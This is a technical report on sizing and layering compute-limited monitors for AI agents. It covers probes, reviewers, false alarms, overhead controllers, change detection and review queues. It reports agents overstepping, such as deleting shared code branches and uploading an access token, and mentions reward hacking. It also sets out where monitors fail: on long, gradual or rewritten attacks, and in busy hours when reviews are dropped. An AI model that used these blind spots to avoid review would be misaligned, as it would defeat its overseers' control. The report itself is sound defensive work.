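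The random reviews are worth having because they can reveal violations that the ranking misses, as can a minimum review rate for low-risk sessions. With the investigations they lead to, the random reviews use about 520 units a day, 44 percent of the total, and find only one violation every 25 days. But if a new fault that the probe can't detect caused ten violations a day, they would have a 94 percent chance of catching at least one within a week.

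Rule checks are a second way to send actions to review, and they use much less compute. The software can send an unapproved deletion to a reviewer whatever the probe's score. If the probe misses 10 percent of violations, the rules catch 40 percent, and their misses are independent, the two together send 1 − (0.1 × 0.6), or 94 percent, of violations to review. Most of the extra compute goes to reviewing the rules' false alarms.

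Lowering the probe's threshold also catches more violations, but with diminishing returns. The sensitivities in the next table are invented, but any useful probe follows the same pattern because violations are most concentrated among the highest scores.

| Sessions the probe flags | Violations the probe catches | Sessions reviewed | Violations that reach an investigator | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
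| 1% | 70% | 5,950 | 5.7 | 760 |
| 5% | 90% | 9,750 | 7.2 | 1,180 |
| 12% | 96% | 16,400 | 7.7 | 1,910 |

Going from 1 to 5 percent uses about 280 units for each additional violation caught, while going from 5 to 12 percent uses about 1,600. Both settings fit the budget, so the choice depends on how much the operator values catching an additional violation.

### When both monitors miss the same violations

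These results assume that the probe and the reviewer miss violations independently. Suppose the probe misses one of the ten daily violations and passes the other nine to the reviewer, which would miss two if it read all ten. If the probe's miss is also one of the reviewer's, the reviewer misses one of the nine and catches eight. If the misses don't overlap, the reviewer misses two and catches seven, and the random reviews add 0.05 on average. The daily total is between 7.05 and 8, with 7.24 for independent misses.

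When the probe and the reviewer tend to miss the same violations, the total caught is higher, because the reviewer would have missed the violations dropped by the probe anyway. But the operator then has no way to discover that kind of violation, because a lower threshold or more random reviews would only send it to a reviewer that can't recognise it.

Overlapping misses do more damage when either monitor can raise an alarm by itself. If the operator had enough compute to run both on every session, they would together catch 98 percent of violations if their misses were independent, but only 90 percent if the reviewer missed everything the probe missed. Monitors of different types are therefore more useful together. Cunningham and colleagues used several monitors to score attempts to get harmful answers from a model. The probe's scores were less correlated with a language-model classifier's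 scores than two such classifiers' scores were with each other. Averaging the probe's score with the classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers' scores. The team chose the weights for each average on the same data it used for the comparison, so the measured gains are probably somewhat too high.

The probe and the reviewer can also raise false alarms on the same sessions. A probe is likely to flag harmless sessions that resemble violations, such as an engineer's test of a deletion script, and those are also the hardest for a reviewer to judge. If the reviewer's false positive rate on flagged sessions were 5 percent instead of 1 percent, investigators would receive about 300 false alarms a day rather than 97, and the total would rise to 1,380 units. Operators should measure a reviewer's error rates on the sessions it will receive, since the rates measured on a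 random batch may be too low.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the operator skips the probe and runs the reviewer on all 100,000 sessions. It flags 8 of the 10 violations and 1 percent of the 99,990 harmless sessions, which is about 1,000 false alarms. Only one alarm in 126 is real. For violations in a share p of sessions, a sensitivity of s and a false positive rate of u, the share of alarms that are real is

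ps / (ps + (1 − p)u)

There are almost 10,000 harmless sessions for each violation, so for half the alarms to be real, the reviewer's false positive rate would have to fall to 0.008 percent, or about one false alarm in 12,500 harmless sessions.

The probe improves these odds because violations make up 9 in 5,000 of the sessions it flags, compared with 1 in 10,000 of all sessions. About one in eight of the reviewer's alarms on flagged sessions is real, compared with about one in 1,200 on randomly chosen sessions. Across both groups, one alarm in 14 is real. Staff would take 15 minutes to check each alarm, so the 97 daily false alarms would take about 24 hours. Reviewing every session would produce 1,000 false alarms a day, which would take 250 hours to check.

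The reviewer still raises too many false alarms for its flags to trigger an automatic response. An operator who shut down every flagged agent would interrupt 97 harmless sessions a day to stop 7 harmful ones. The investigating agent tries to tell the harmful sessions from the harmless ones, using files and logs that the reviewer didn't have.

### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI published the structure of its internal monitoring system on October 29, 2026. It has four automated layers, followed by a response from people:

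| Layer | What runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes |
| 1 | A model-based reviewer |
| 2 | An investigative agent |
| 3 | An automated investigation |

The purpose is to let responders intervene before an incident escalates. The first three layers match those of the example deployment, but OpenAI's overhead is roughly 20 percent, compared with 1.2 percent in the example.

The example also shows why an operator might add a fourth layer. Suppose the investigating agent clears 95 percent of the false alarms it receives and confirms 90 percent of the violations. It would pass on about 11 cases a day, more than half of them real violations. The operator could use 20 units on each, enough to search for related activity in other sessions, and the total would still be only about 1,410 units. Such a search matters when agents act together. In the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, for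 example, a verdict on any one agent's session would have covered only part of what happened. However, the investigating agent would miss some violations, so 6.5 a day would reach the fourth layer, compared with the 7.2 that reached the third.

### Layers built against misuse

The most detailed public results come from systems built to stop people from misusing a model, which is a different problem from an agent overstepping its instructions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also partly separates the two problems. It describes close monitoring of the behaviour of models used inside the company, and protection against both misuse and misalignment for models released to customers.

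Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic built classifiers to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version added 23 percent to the compute needed to run the model and refused 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic. The team tested four designs. Paid testers tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions, and an attack counted as high-risk if it worked on more than five of them.

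| Design | Compute, relative to the first design | High-risk attacks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for the user's message and the model's reply | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the message and reply together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier on everything, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
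| A probe on everything, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Reading the message and reply together helps because a coded reply can look harmless without the request that explains the code. It also uses more compute, so the third design first screens all traffic with a small classifier. This classifier uses a third as much compute as the larger one and passes on about 10 percent of traffic to it. Together, the two use 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 times as much compute as the larger classifier would use on all traffic. The small classifier accounts for about three quarters of that because it reads everything.

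A probe removes most of this remaining compute. In the final design, it passes on about 5.5 percent of traffic, so the total is close to 0.055 times the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. That is about an eighth of 0.43, which matches the reduction the team reports. Layering explains only part of the difference between 150 and 3.5 percent, because switching to a newer, more efficient classifier cut compute to a third by itself.

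When the probe passes a conversation to the classifier, the final score is a weighted average of the two, with 55 percent of the weight on the probe's score and 45 percent on the classifier's. An operator could combine scores for agents in the same way, so that a session the reviewer found only slightly suspicious would still raise an alarm if the probe's score was very high.

The refusal rate, measured over a month in which the system scored real traffic without blocking anything, is more reliable than the attack counts. One success in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate from almost zero to 0.028 per thousand, a range that includes the measured rates of all four designs. The tests therefore don't establish that the last design is the most secure, but they do show that layering made the system use much less compute without an obvious loss of protection.

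In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and flags it if the score is above an upper one. A language model decides only the cases in between, so the system saves compute on obvious attacks as well as obviously harmless prompts.

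Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received about 8 percent of prompts, produced fewer errors than using either alone. Even with about a fiftieth of Flash's compute, the combination did better than Flash. In this comparison, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. The margins of error were wide and often overlapped, so the saving in compute is better established than the gain in accuracy. The work informed the probes that Google has since deployed with Gemini.

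The upper threshold is less suitable for agents. It makes sense when the response is to refuse one prompt, but if the response is to stop an agent halfway through a long task, the operator will usually want a reviewer to confirm even a very high score.

### Checking an agent's own actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a layered check for cases where the agent goes beyond a legitimate request. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from Anthropic's incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. In Claude Code's manual mode, users have to approve such steps, but they accept 93 percent of these requests and tend to stop reading them closely. Auto mode, now the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, has a language model decide instead.

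The layer that uses the least compute is a set of fixed rules. They allow tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can check through version control. A reviewer built on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks shell commands, web requests and most other actions before they run. Its first stage outputs yes or no in a single token and is told to block if in doubt. If it blocks, a second stage reads the same text and reasons before deciding. Only the final instruction differs, so the second stage can reuse almost all the cached results from the first and needs new compute mainly to write out its reasoning.

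| Test | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff's agents (10,000): share blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases of an agent overstepping (52): share missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out (1,000): share missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95 percent of the false alarms. It also clears about 11 percent of the real oversteps it receives, which shows how a later layer lowers total sensitivity. The 17 percent miss rate is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent.

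In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A third stage built on the same model might well repeat this mistake.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. This prevents the agent from persuading the reviewer to make a bad decision, and keeps out instructions hidden in a web page or file. A separate probe scans the tools' results and warns the agent about suspicious text. Without the other text, the reviewer sometimes can't tell where the agent got a detail, such as the number of a job it is trying to cancel. In tests, though, adding that text made the reviewer worse at catching oversteps.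 Showing it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Agents that delegate work need additional checks. When one agent gives another a task, a reviewer watching only the second agent sees the first agent's instructions as if they were a user's request. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, and reviews the second agent's actions before its results go back to the first.

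The 0.4 percent false positive rate applies to single tool calls. If a session contains 100 calls and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block is 33 percent. Auto mode can tolerate this because a block doesn't end the session. The agent receives the reason for the block and can look for a safer way to continue. The software stops the agent only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

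Anthropic's later update, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that the block rate stayed the same however long a session lasted. This suggests that the reviewer doesn't become stricter or more lenient as a session goes on, although a steady block rate could hide a change in what the reviewer misses. Anthropic also concludes from sessions in May and June 2026 that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions than manual approval. It had a model rate the harm from 0, for a reversible change to a user's own files, to 10, for something like leaking a company's entire source code. The comparison covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, so it leaves out any harm those systems missed.

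An operator who monitors agents can copy the layers and compute calculations of the misuse systems, but can't assume the same error rates. Cunningham and colleagues had about 7,000 recorded exchanges with attackers to test their probe on, while Anthropic had 52 real oversteps. The signs of trouble also differ. A probe can learn to recognise the harmful content in a request for help with a weapon, but an agent that deletes the wrong branch may be using ordinary commands and trying to help.

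Probes can detect at least one kind of misbehaviour by agents. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear signal in models' activations during reward hacking, which means cheating to get a high score instead of doing the task. Goodfire built probes that detect this signal in real time. An honest mistake may leave no such signal, however. If an agent deletes a live database that it believes is a test copy, its activations may look much like those of an agent doing legitimate work.

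### Inputs the probe has never seen

A probe may fail on inputs unlike its training examples, which is a serious objection to putting it first. Kramár and colleagues found very large failures of this kind. They trained probes on short prompts and on conversations, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, mostly computer code. They also tested the probes on conversations that gradually became malicious and on attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

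| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Gradual attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Probe that learns which tokens to weight (attention probe) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe that uses only the highest token scores | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 3.9% | 44.0% |
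| Attention probe that averages within short windows and uses the highest | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

Averaging fails on long prompts because 100 harmful tokens among 900,000 harmless ones barely change the average. Using the highest score avoids this, but a long harmless prompt has more chances to produce a stray high score, and the probe flags almost half of such prompts. The short-window version averages over ten tokens at a time, which smooths out single spikes without diluting a harmful passage.

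Agents are especially exposed to this problem because a coding agent may read thousands of files before it does anything wrong. If the probe in the example deployment caught only 12 percent of violations, as the attention probe did on long prompts, about 1.3 of the ten daily violations would reach an investigator, fewer than the 1.6 that random review finds with the full 2 percent budget. The layered monitoring in the example does better than random review only if the probe catches at least 16 percent of violations.

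A second layer can't correct this failure unless low-scoring sessions can also reach it. In Google's design, the language model never receives a prompt that scores below the lower threshold. Flash missed only 6 percent of the attacks in long prompts, but that doesn't help with attacks the probe has already screened out.

Kramár and colleagues reply that better designs and more varied training data can fix much of the problem. Their short-window probe cut misses on long prompts to 3 percent without long training examples. Training an attention probe on long prompts cut misses to 1.3 percent but took 22 times as much compute.

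The reply is convincing for changes in input length but much less so for other changes. The short-window probe still missed 26 percent of the gradual attacks and 42 percent of the rewritten ones. Flash did better but still missed 14 and 21 percent, respectively. The team also says its methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

A probe's measured sensitivity therefore applies to the kinds of session it was tested on, and it can fall sharply when agents get a new tool or start doing longer tasks. A new model needs a new probe, because a probe's weights fit the activations of the model it was trained on. Until the operator has tested the probe on the new sessions, it would be safer to spend more of the budget on random reviews, which don't depend on the probe's score.

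## Staying within the budget as load and risk change

The overheads worked out so far are daily averages, but agents rarely work evenly through the day. Suppose the example deployment runs 9,000 sessions an hour for eight busy hours and 1,750 an hour for the other 16, which makes 100,000 a day. Reviewing a random 20 percent of them as they finish takes 180 units an hour in the busy period and 35 in the quiet one. The total is still 2,000 units a day, but chips that supply the average of 83 units an hour can't keep up during the busy hours. The operator could lower the sampling rate until the busiest hour fits, but more than half the day's budget would then go unused.

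### Switching monitoring off to hold a cap

*Software Monitoring with Controllable Overhead* (Huang, Seyster and colleagues, 2012) solves this problem for ordinary programs with a feedback controller. The user sets a target overhead. The controller measures how long monitoring takes and switches it off when it takes too much time. It switches monitoring back on as soon as the target allows, so that the monitor observes as many events as possible.

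The controller works with monitoring's share of total running time, which is slightly lower than the overhead. If a program takes 100 seconds alone and 125 with monitoring, the overhead is 25 percent and the share is 20 percent. For a single source of events, the controller repeats a cycle. Monitoring stays on for a time τ until an event arrives, and the monitor takes a time p to process it. The controller then switches monitoring off for

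d = p/m − (τ + p)

where m is the target share. If d is zero or negative, monitoring stays on. Here are four cycles with a target share of 10 percent:

| Cycle | Wait for an event (τ) | Processing (p) | Monitoring off (d) | Length of cycle | Share spent monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 ms | 1 ms | 6 ms | 10 ms | 10% |
| 2 | 1 ms | 1 ms | 8 ms | 10 ms | 10% |
| 3 | 15 ms | 1 ms | 0 ms | 16 ms | 6.3% |
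| 4 | 2 ms | 2 ms | 16 ms | 20 ms | 10% |

When events arrive quickly, as in the second cycle, the controller leaves monitoring off for longer. In the third cycle, the event took so long to arrive that monitoring could stay on. The fourth event took twice as long to process, so the controller doubled the length of the cycle. Monitoring used 5 of the 56 milliseconds, or 8.9 percent.

### One controller or one per source

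Huang and colleagues tried two ways of sharing the target among a program's many sources of events, such as its functions or blocks of memory. The simpler one uses a single global controller. Each time the program calls a function, the controller checks whether monitoring has taken more than its target share of the whole run so far. If it has, the program runs an unmonitored copy of the function.

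The other design gives every source its own controller and an equal share of the total target. A primary controller redistributes whatever the quiet sources don't use. At regular intervals, it calculates how far total monitoring is from the total target, adds this error to the earlier ones, and adjusts every source's target by a fixed fraction of the sum.

Suppose two sources share a target of 10 percent, so each starts with 5. The first has enough events to use any share it is given, but the second has only enough to use 1 percent. The total is 6 percent, 4 points short of the target. If the fixed fraction is 0.1, each source's target rises by 0.4 points to 5.4 percent. In the next interval the shortfall is 3.6 points and the sum of errors is 7.6, so each source's target rises to 5 + 0.1 × 7.6 = 5.76 percent. This continues until the first source uses 9 percent and the second uses 1.

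If the second source then becomes equally busy, the two together use 18 percent, and the first correction lowers each target by only 0.8 points. Monitoring therefore exceeds the cap for a while after a sudden rise in load. A larger fraction corrects the error faster but can overcorrect. In tests with an interval of 0.4 seconds, larger fractions made the targets swing so widely that the controller sometimes switched monitoring off almost completely.

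Huang and colleagues tested both designs on a monitor that records the range of values each whole-number variable takes. On the compression program bzip2, where one variable changed 2.5 billion times and others only once or twice, both designs kept overhead close to targets between 10 and 100 percent. Neither could reduce overhead below about 4 percent, because the controller and the unused instrumentation took time even with a target of zero. On the search program grep, overhead levelled off at 9 percent because the monitor was already observing more than 99 percent of events.

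At a 10 percent target, the two designs were about equally accurate overall. Separate controllers did better on variables that rarely changed. The global controller collected no data on the range of three variables that changed between 10 and 100 times, because their changes came during busy periods when monitoring was mostly off. But it did better on variables that changed more than a million times, because its simpler calculations left more time for monitoring.

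An operator of agents could treat each team or type of task as a source. With one global cap, thousands of coding sessions could leave few or no reviews for a payments agent that runs a few times a day. A separate controller would reserve some for that agent, and its calculations would take almost no compute compared with a review. But a range monitor can miss events with unusually little harm because successive values of a variable are often close together, whereas an agent's last ten harmless actions are much weaker evidence about the eleventh.

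### An earlier cap for Java programs

Arnold, Vechev and Yahav (2008) had already built a monitoring system, *QVM*, that lets the user cap its overhead. The user might allow 5 to 10 percent on a live system and 100 percent during testing. QVM is a modified Java virtual machine, the software that runs Java programs. It keeps a separate sampling rate for each place in the code that creates objects and lowers the rates where monitoring takes the most time, so places that rarely run can remain fully monitored.

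Once QVM selects an object, it follows every relevant operation on it, which avoids the false alarms that skipped events can cause. But one busy, long-lived object can use up the budget. QVM then stops monitoring that object partway through its life, in an emergency shutdown.

Arnold and colleagues deliberately chose rules that were slow to check. Full monitoring of some of these rules made programs take about ten times as long to run. Overhead was generally close to the cap at 5, 10 and 20 percent, but coverage depended on the program. For a Java compiler that full monitoring slowed by about 970 percent, QVM followed 9 percent of the relevant objects under a 10 percent cap and 49 percent under a 100 percent cap. Even at a 5 percent cap, in every test program, QVM followed at least one object from nearly every place in the code that created them. A single global sampling rate missed many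 of these places in at least half the programs. In everyday use of 13 applications, QVM found 82 places where a program failed to release files, images or similar resources.

Huang and colleagues point out that two of QVM's test programs reached about 26 percent overhead with a 20 percent cap, while their own worst result for bzip2 was 22.7 percent. They attribute the difference to their use of control theory, but the two teams tested different programs in different languages.

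A system can also stay within its overall cap while one part of it has a long delay. Arnold and colleagues describe two threads that each run for one second. A 10 percent cap allows 0.2 seconds of monitoring in total, but if all of it falls on one thread, the user waits 20 percent longer. The same could happen to agents that wait for reviews, so an average overhead of 2 percent is a poor measure of how long any one agent was held up.

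### Spending more where a violation is closer

*Adaptive Runtime Verification* (Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues, 2012) allocates the budget according to how soon each monitored object is expected to break a rule, rather than by activity as the controllers above do. The system combines the rule's automaton with a statistical model of the program to calculate the expected number of steps before a violation. The inverse of this number is the object's criticality, which is 0.25 if a violation is four steps away on average and 0.02 if it is 50 steps away. Monitoring then shifts towards the objects with the highest criticality. The system computes these values in advance and looks them up during the run, using an estimate of the automaton's state when it has missed events.

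They tested the idea on Btrfs, a file system in Linux, with a rule that a thread must hold an object's lock when it uses the object's protected data. The software monitored a random share of function calls. In addition, the processor's debugging hardware could watch one object per thread continuously. The team inserted a violation and compared three ways of using the hardware:

| Share of function calls monitored | Violation detected, hardware off | Violation detected, object chosen at random | Violation detected, most critical object chosen |
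|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.0% | 57.4% | 50.1% |
| 75% | 31.2% | 69.3% | 79.4% |
| 85% | 34.1% | 72.3% | 85.1% |

Choosing by criticality helped at the two higher rates, even though most threads had only two objects to choose between. It did worse than chance at 50 percent, and the team says its measure of criticality needs to work better at low overheads. That is a serious weakness for an operator who can review only 20 percent of sessions. On a version of Btrfs with no violation, the monitor also raised between 17 and 47 false alarms at the 75 percent rate and more than 5,400 at 85 percent, whichever way the team used the hardware. The team couldn't explain the increase. The experiment used fixed sampling rates instead of a feedback controller, so it doesn't test whether a system can stay under a cap while it shifts monitoring towards danger.

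An operator can't reliably count the steps an agent has left, because its next steps are too hard to predict, but can use simpler signs of danger. For instance, once an agent has opened a file of customer records, a single email could leak them. Under the assumptions used earlier for a 40-action session with caching, a reviewer that reads after every action adds 40 percent to the session's compute, and one that reads once at the end adds 10 percent. With a 2 percent budget, the operator could review the most dangerous 2 percent of sessions after every action, which takes 0.8 percentage points, and use the other 1.2 points to review 12 percent of sessions once at the end.

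Layered monitors already do something similar for agents, because a high probe score triggers a review that uses more compute. But the score reflects how suspicious the activity looks now, and an agent that has just opened a customer file for a good reason may not look suspicious.

### Noticing a change while skipping most sessions

Danger can also rise for a whole category of sessions at once, for example after a faulty tool update. The operator wants to detect the rise quickly, but without reviewing every session when nothing is wrong. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection.

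Suppose a reviewer normally flags 1 percent of sessions in a category, and a fault raises this to 10 percent. CUSUM, the standard method for detecting such a change, keeps a running total. Each review adds the natural logarithm of a ratio, the probability of its result after the fault divided by the probability before it. A flag adds ln(0.10/0.01), or 2.30, and a clean verdict adds ln(0.90/0.99), or −0.095. The total never falls below zero, and the operator raises an alarm when it passes a threshold. A threshold of ln(10,000), or 9.2, guarantees an average of at least 10,000 reviews between false alarms. After the fault appears, the total rises by an average of 0.144 per review, so the alarm takes about 9.2/0.144, or 64, reviews.

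*Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2013) lets the total fall below zero and uses the shortfall to decide how many observations to skip. While the total is negative, the monitor skips every observation and adds a small fixed amount, μ, to the total each time. It starts reviewing again when the total gets back to zero. If μ is 0.024, a clean review that starts from zero leads to four skipped sessions. A flag lifts the total to 2.3, and the monitor then reviews every session until the total is negative again, which takes 25 clean reviews in a row.

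The share of sessions reviewed before any change is roughly

μ / (μ + D)

where D is the average fall in the total per review while nothing is wrong. Here D is 0.071, so the monitor reviews about 25 percent of sessions. After the fault appears, it makes about ten clean reviews, on average, that each lead to four skipped sessions. Skipping therefore adds about 40 sessions to the delay. The next table compares this with reviewing everything and with a random 25 percent sample, using the same threshold for each.

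| Threshold | Delay if the operator reviews every session | Delay with skipping | Delay with a random 25 percent sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2 | 64 sessions | 104 sessions | 255 sessions |
| 13.8 | 96 sessions | 136 sessions | 382 sessions |

Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms lengthens every delay, but skipping still adds only about 40 sessions. Banerjee and Veeravalli proved more generally that, for any fixed share of observations before the change, the extra delay stays below a constant as false alarms become rarer. The proportional increase in delay therefore shrinks towards zero, though in this example it is still about 60 percent at the lower threshold.

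The method detects large, lasting changes well but small ones poorly. If a fault causes a violation in one session in 800, the share of flagged sessions rises only from 1 to about 1.1 percent. Even if the operator reviews every session, the running total takes almost 190,000 sessions to reach a threshold of 9.2, and the fault would cause more than 200 violations in that time. The calculation also assumes that results are independent and that the operator knows both flag rates. In practice, the share of flagged sessions may rise simply because customers have started giving agents a new kind of task.

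One reviewer can use the same statistic to cover many categories. The reviewer checks a session from one category and moves to the next category after a clean verdict. After a flag, the reviewer stays with that category until the running total falls back to zero. In *Optimum Multi-Stream Sequential Change-Point Detection With Sampling Control*, Xu, Mei and Moustakides (2021) proved that if only one stream (here, a category) changes, a monitor that observes one stream at a time takes only a constant amount of time longer to detect the change than a monitor that observes them all.

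That constant grows with the number of streams. With 50 categories and the flag rates above, the reviewer makes about ten clean visits to the faulty category before it stays there. After each clean visit, it makes a round of the other 49 categories. In total, it needs roughly 700 reviews to raise the alarm. If it took one session from each category in rotation, it would need about 3,200. Sharing the categories among several reviewers shortens the rounds.

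No published work appears to test quickest change detection with skipped observations or the feedback controllers above on AI agents. The change detector would be easier to try, because an operator could run it on stored verdicts and compare its alarms with known faults.

### Queues and late alerts

An operator can also stay within a compute cap by letting reviews wait. In the example deployment, 1,800 sessions an hour need review in the busy period, but the chips can handle only 833. The queue grows by 967 an hour and reaches about 7,700 after eight hours. The last session to join it waits more than nine hours. The reviewers then need the other 16 hours of the day to clear the backlog. The operator uses exactly 2,000 units a day and reviews 20 percent of sessions, but many alerts arrive long after the agent has finished.

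Queues form even when the average load is steady, because sessions don't finish at regular intervals. For a single reviewer with random arrivals and review times that vary widely, the standard formula for the average wait is

wait = S × u / (1 − u)

where S is the average time per review and u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. If a review takes one minute, the average wait is 4 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80 percent of the time, 19 minutes at 95 percent and 99 minutes at 99 percent. Several reviewers sharing a queue have shorter waits, but these also rise steeply near full use. An operator who wants fast alerts therefore has to leave some monitoring capacity idle.

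OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents has become faster in at least one respect. In March 2026, its system reviewed coding agents' sessions after they ended, according to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026). The system OpenAI described in August runs its activation probes on every token as the agent's model writes it, and only cases that go on to the later stages have to queue.

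OpenAI aims to raise alerts within 30 minutes, but its August description doesn't give measured times. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Even if OpenAI meets both deadlines, an agent could keep working for about an hour after the first sign of trouble, long enough for about 20 more actions at three minutes each.

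The pause rule also determines what happens when staff are overloaded. Suppose three critical alerts arrive together, one person is on duty and each alert takes 15 minutes to check. The third check would finish after 45 minutes, so the person has to pause the activity that triggered the third alert at 30 minutes, even if it is harmless. Without the rule, a possibly harmful agent would keep running while its alert waited.

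### When the queue overflows

If reviews must start within 30 minutes, the example deployment's queue can hold about 417 sessions. It fills up 26 minutes into the busy period. The operator then has to drop some reviews, accept longer delays or hold back the agents.

| Response | Effect in the busy hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the excess reviews | Reviewers cover 9.3% of sessions instead of 20% | The chance of catching a single violation falls from 16% to 7.4% |
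| Let the queue grow | Reviewers eventually cover 20% of sessions | Some reviews start more than nine hours late |
| Hold back new sessions | Agents run 4,167 sessions an hour instead of 9,000 | The operator postpones 54% of the work |

If the operator drops reviews in busy hours and uses the spare capacity at night, reviewers can cover 48 percent of sessions in the quiet hours. They still catch 1.6 violations a day if violations are equally common at all times. But a person who knows the pattern can choose the busy hours, when the chance of being caught is 7.4 percent instead of 38 percent. Staff are also likely to launch their most important work then. An operator who drops reviews should at least do so at random within each risk category and record how many it drops, or the coverage figure will be wrong.

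Letting the queue grow loses no reviews, and it suits violations that the operator can still correct the next day, such as a report saved in the wrong folder. But a repeated fault can do more harm while it waits for review. If an agent sends one customer's data to the wrong address every hour, a nine-hour wait allows nine more leaks.

Holding back agents keeps both coverage and speed, but a lot of work can be lost. OpenAI accepted this loss in summer 2026, when it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment so that it could secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. Claude Code's auto mode holds agents back on a much smaller scale, by making most actions wait for a reviewer's verdict.

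An operator can combine the three responses. If a tenth of sessions have write access, as before, there are about 900 of them an hour in the busy period. The operator could hold these sessions' final changes until a review and postpone all other reviews until the evening. The queue would then grow by only 67 sessions an hour, and the longest wait would be about 38 minutes instead of nine hours. This works only if the other sessions can do little harm before they are reviewed.

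### Bursts of suspicious activity

In ordinary software, a burst of events can increase the work of monitoring without adding much to the program's own running time. A cap set as a percentage of that running time then forces the monitor to skip a larger share of events during the burst. Every action an agent takes requires its model to run, so the compute allowed under a percentage cap rises with the agent's activity and coverage stays steady, provided the operator can obtain more chips at busy times.

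Even a percentage cap fails when activity becomes more suspicious without becoming more frequent. If a new fault made the layered monitor's probe flag 30 percent of sessions instead of 5 percent, reviewing them along with a random 5 percent of the rest would raise the total to about 3,450 units a day before any investigations. A controller that enforced the 2,000-unit cap by raising the probe's threshold would reduce the flagged share to less than 15 percent of sessions, so more than half of those flagged at the old threshold would lose their review during the incident. QVM's emergency shutdown has the same flaw, since it stops monitoring objects because they are so active.

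The operator can prepare for this by setting the cap over a longer period. The layered monitor normally uses about 1,180 of its 2,000 daily units. Ten ordinary days leave 8,200 units unused, enough to cover the extra 1,450 units a day for more than five days. Using those saved units requires chips that the operator can switch from other work at short notice. If none are available, the operator can hold back the affected category of agents until the reviewers catch up.

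## Drawing conclusions from a record with gaps

When a monitor skips events, switches off to stay under a cap or loses some of its input, its record has a gap, a stretch of events it did not observe. An operator who treats such a record as complete may clear a session in which the monitor missed a violation, or may treat a legitimate action as a violation because the monitor missed its approval. Researchers in runtime verification have worked out which verdicts are still certain after a gap, and how to estimate a probability when no verdict is certain.

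### Verdicts that survive a gap

A monitor might miss one event while checking the rule that an agent must not delete a file before approval. That event could have been an approval, a deletion or anything else, so the monitor has to track every state the automaton might now be in.

| Record | Possible states of the automaton | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, gap, deletion | Approved | Satisfied |
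| Deletion, gap, approval | Violated | Violated |
| File read, gap, deletion | Approved or violated | Undecided |

In the first two records, the monitor reached its verdict before the gap, and no event can change it. In the third, the gap may or may not contain an approval. Later events can't settle which, because both possible states are permanent. If the monitor misses even one event while it is waiting for an approval, it can't reach a definite verdict on this rule for the rest of that session unless someone recovers the event.

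Some rules can't be decided even from a complete record. *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?* (Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister, 2021) discusses rules that require something to keep happening forever. If a rule says that an agent must always eventually send another status report, no finite record can prove that the agent will follow the rule or that it will break it.

A monitor can sometimes reach a verdict even if it missed earlier events. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer, 2020) uses the rule that a program must not change a list while stepping through it. Suppose the monitor sees the program start stepping through the list, misses two events, and then sees a change followed by another step. The program has broken the rule whatever the two missing events were. If the monitor sees the change but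 misses the next event, the verdict is undecided, because that event could have been a forbidden step or another change.

Their monitor tracks all possible states and reports a violation only if every one of them is a violation. It therefore never raises a false alarm, and they prove that no other monitor with this guarantee can report more violations from the same incomplete record. The monitor can also take into account which kinds of event may be missing. For example, if the software around an agent records every approval, a deletion after a gap with no approval on record is certain to be a violation.

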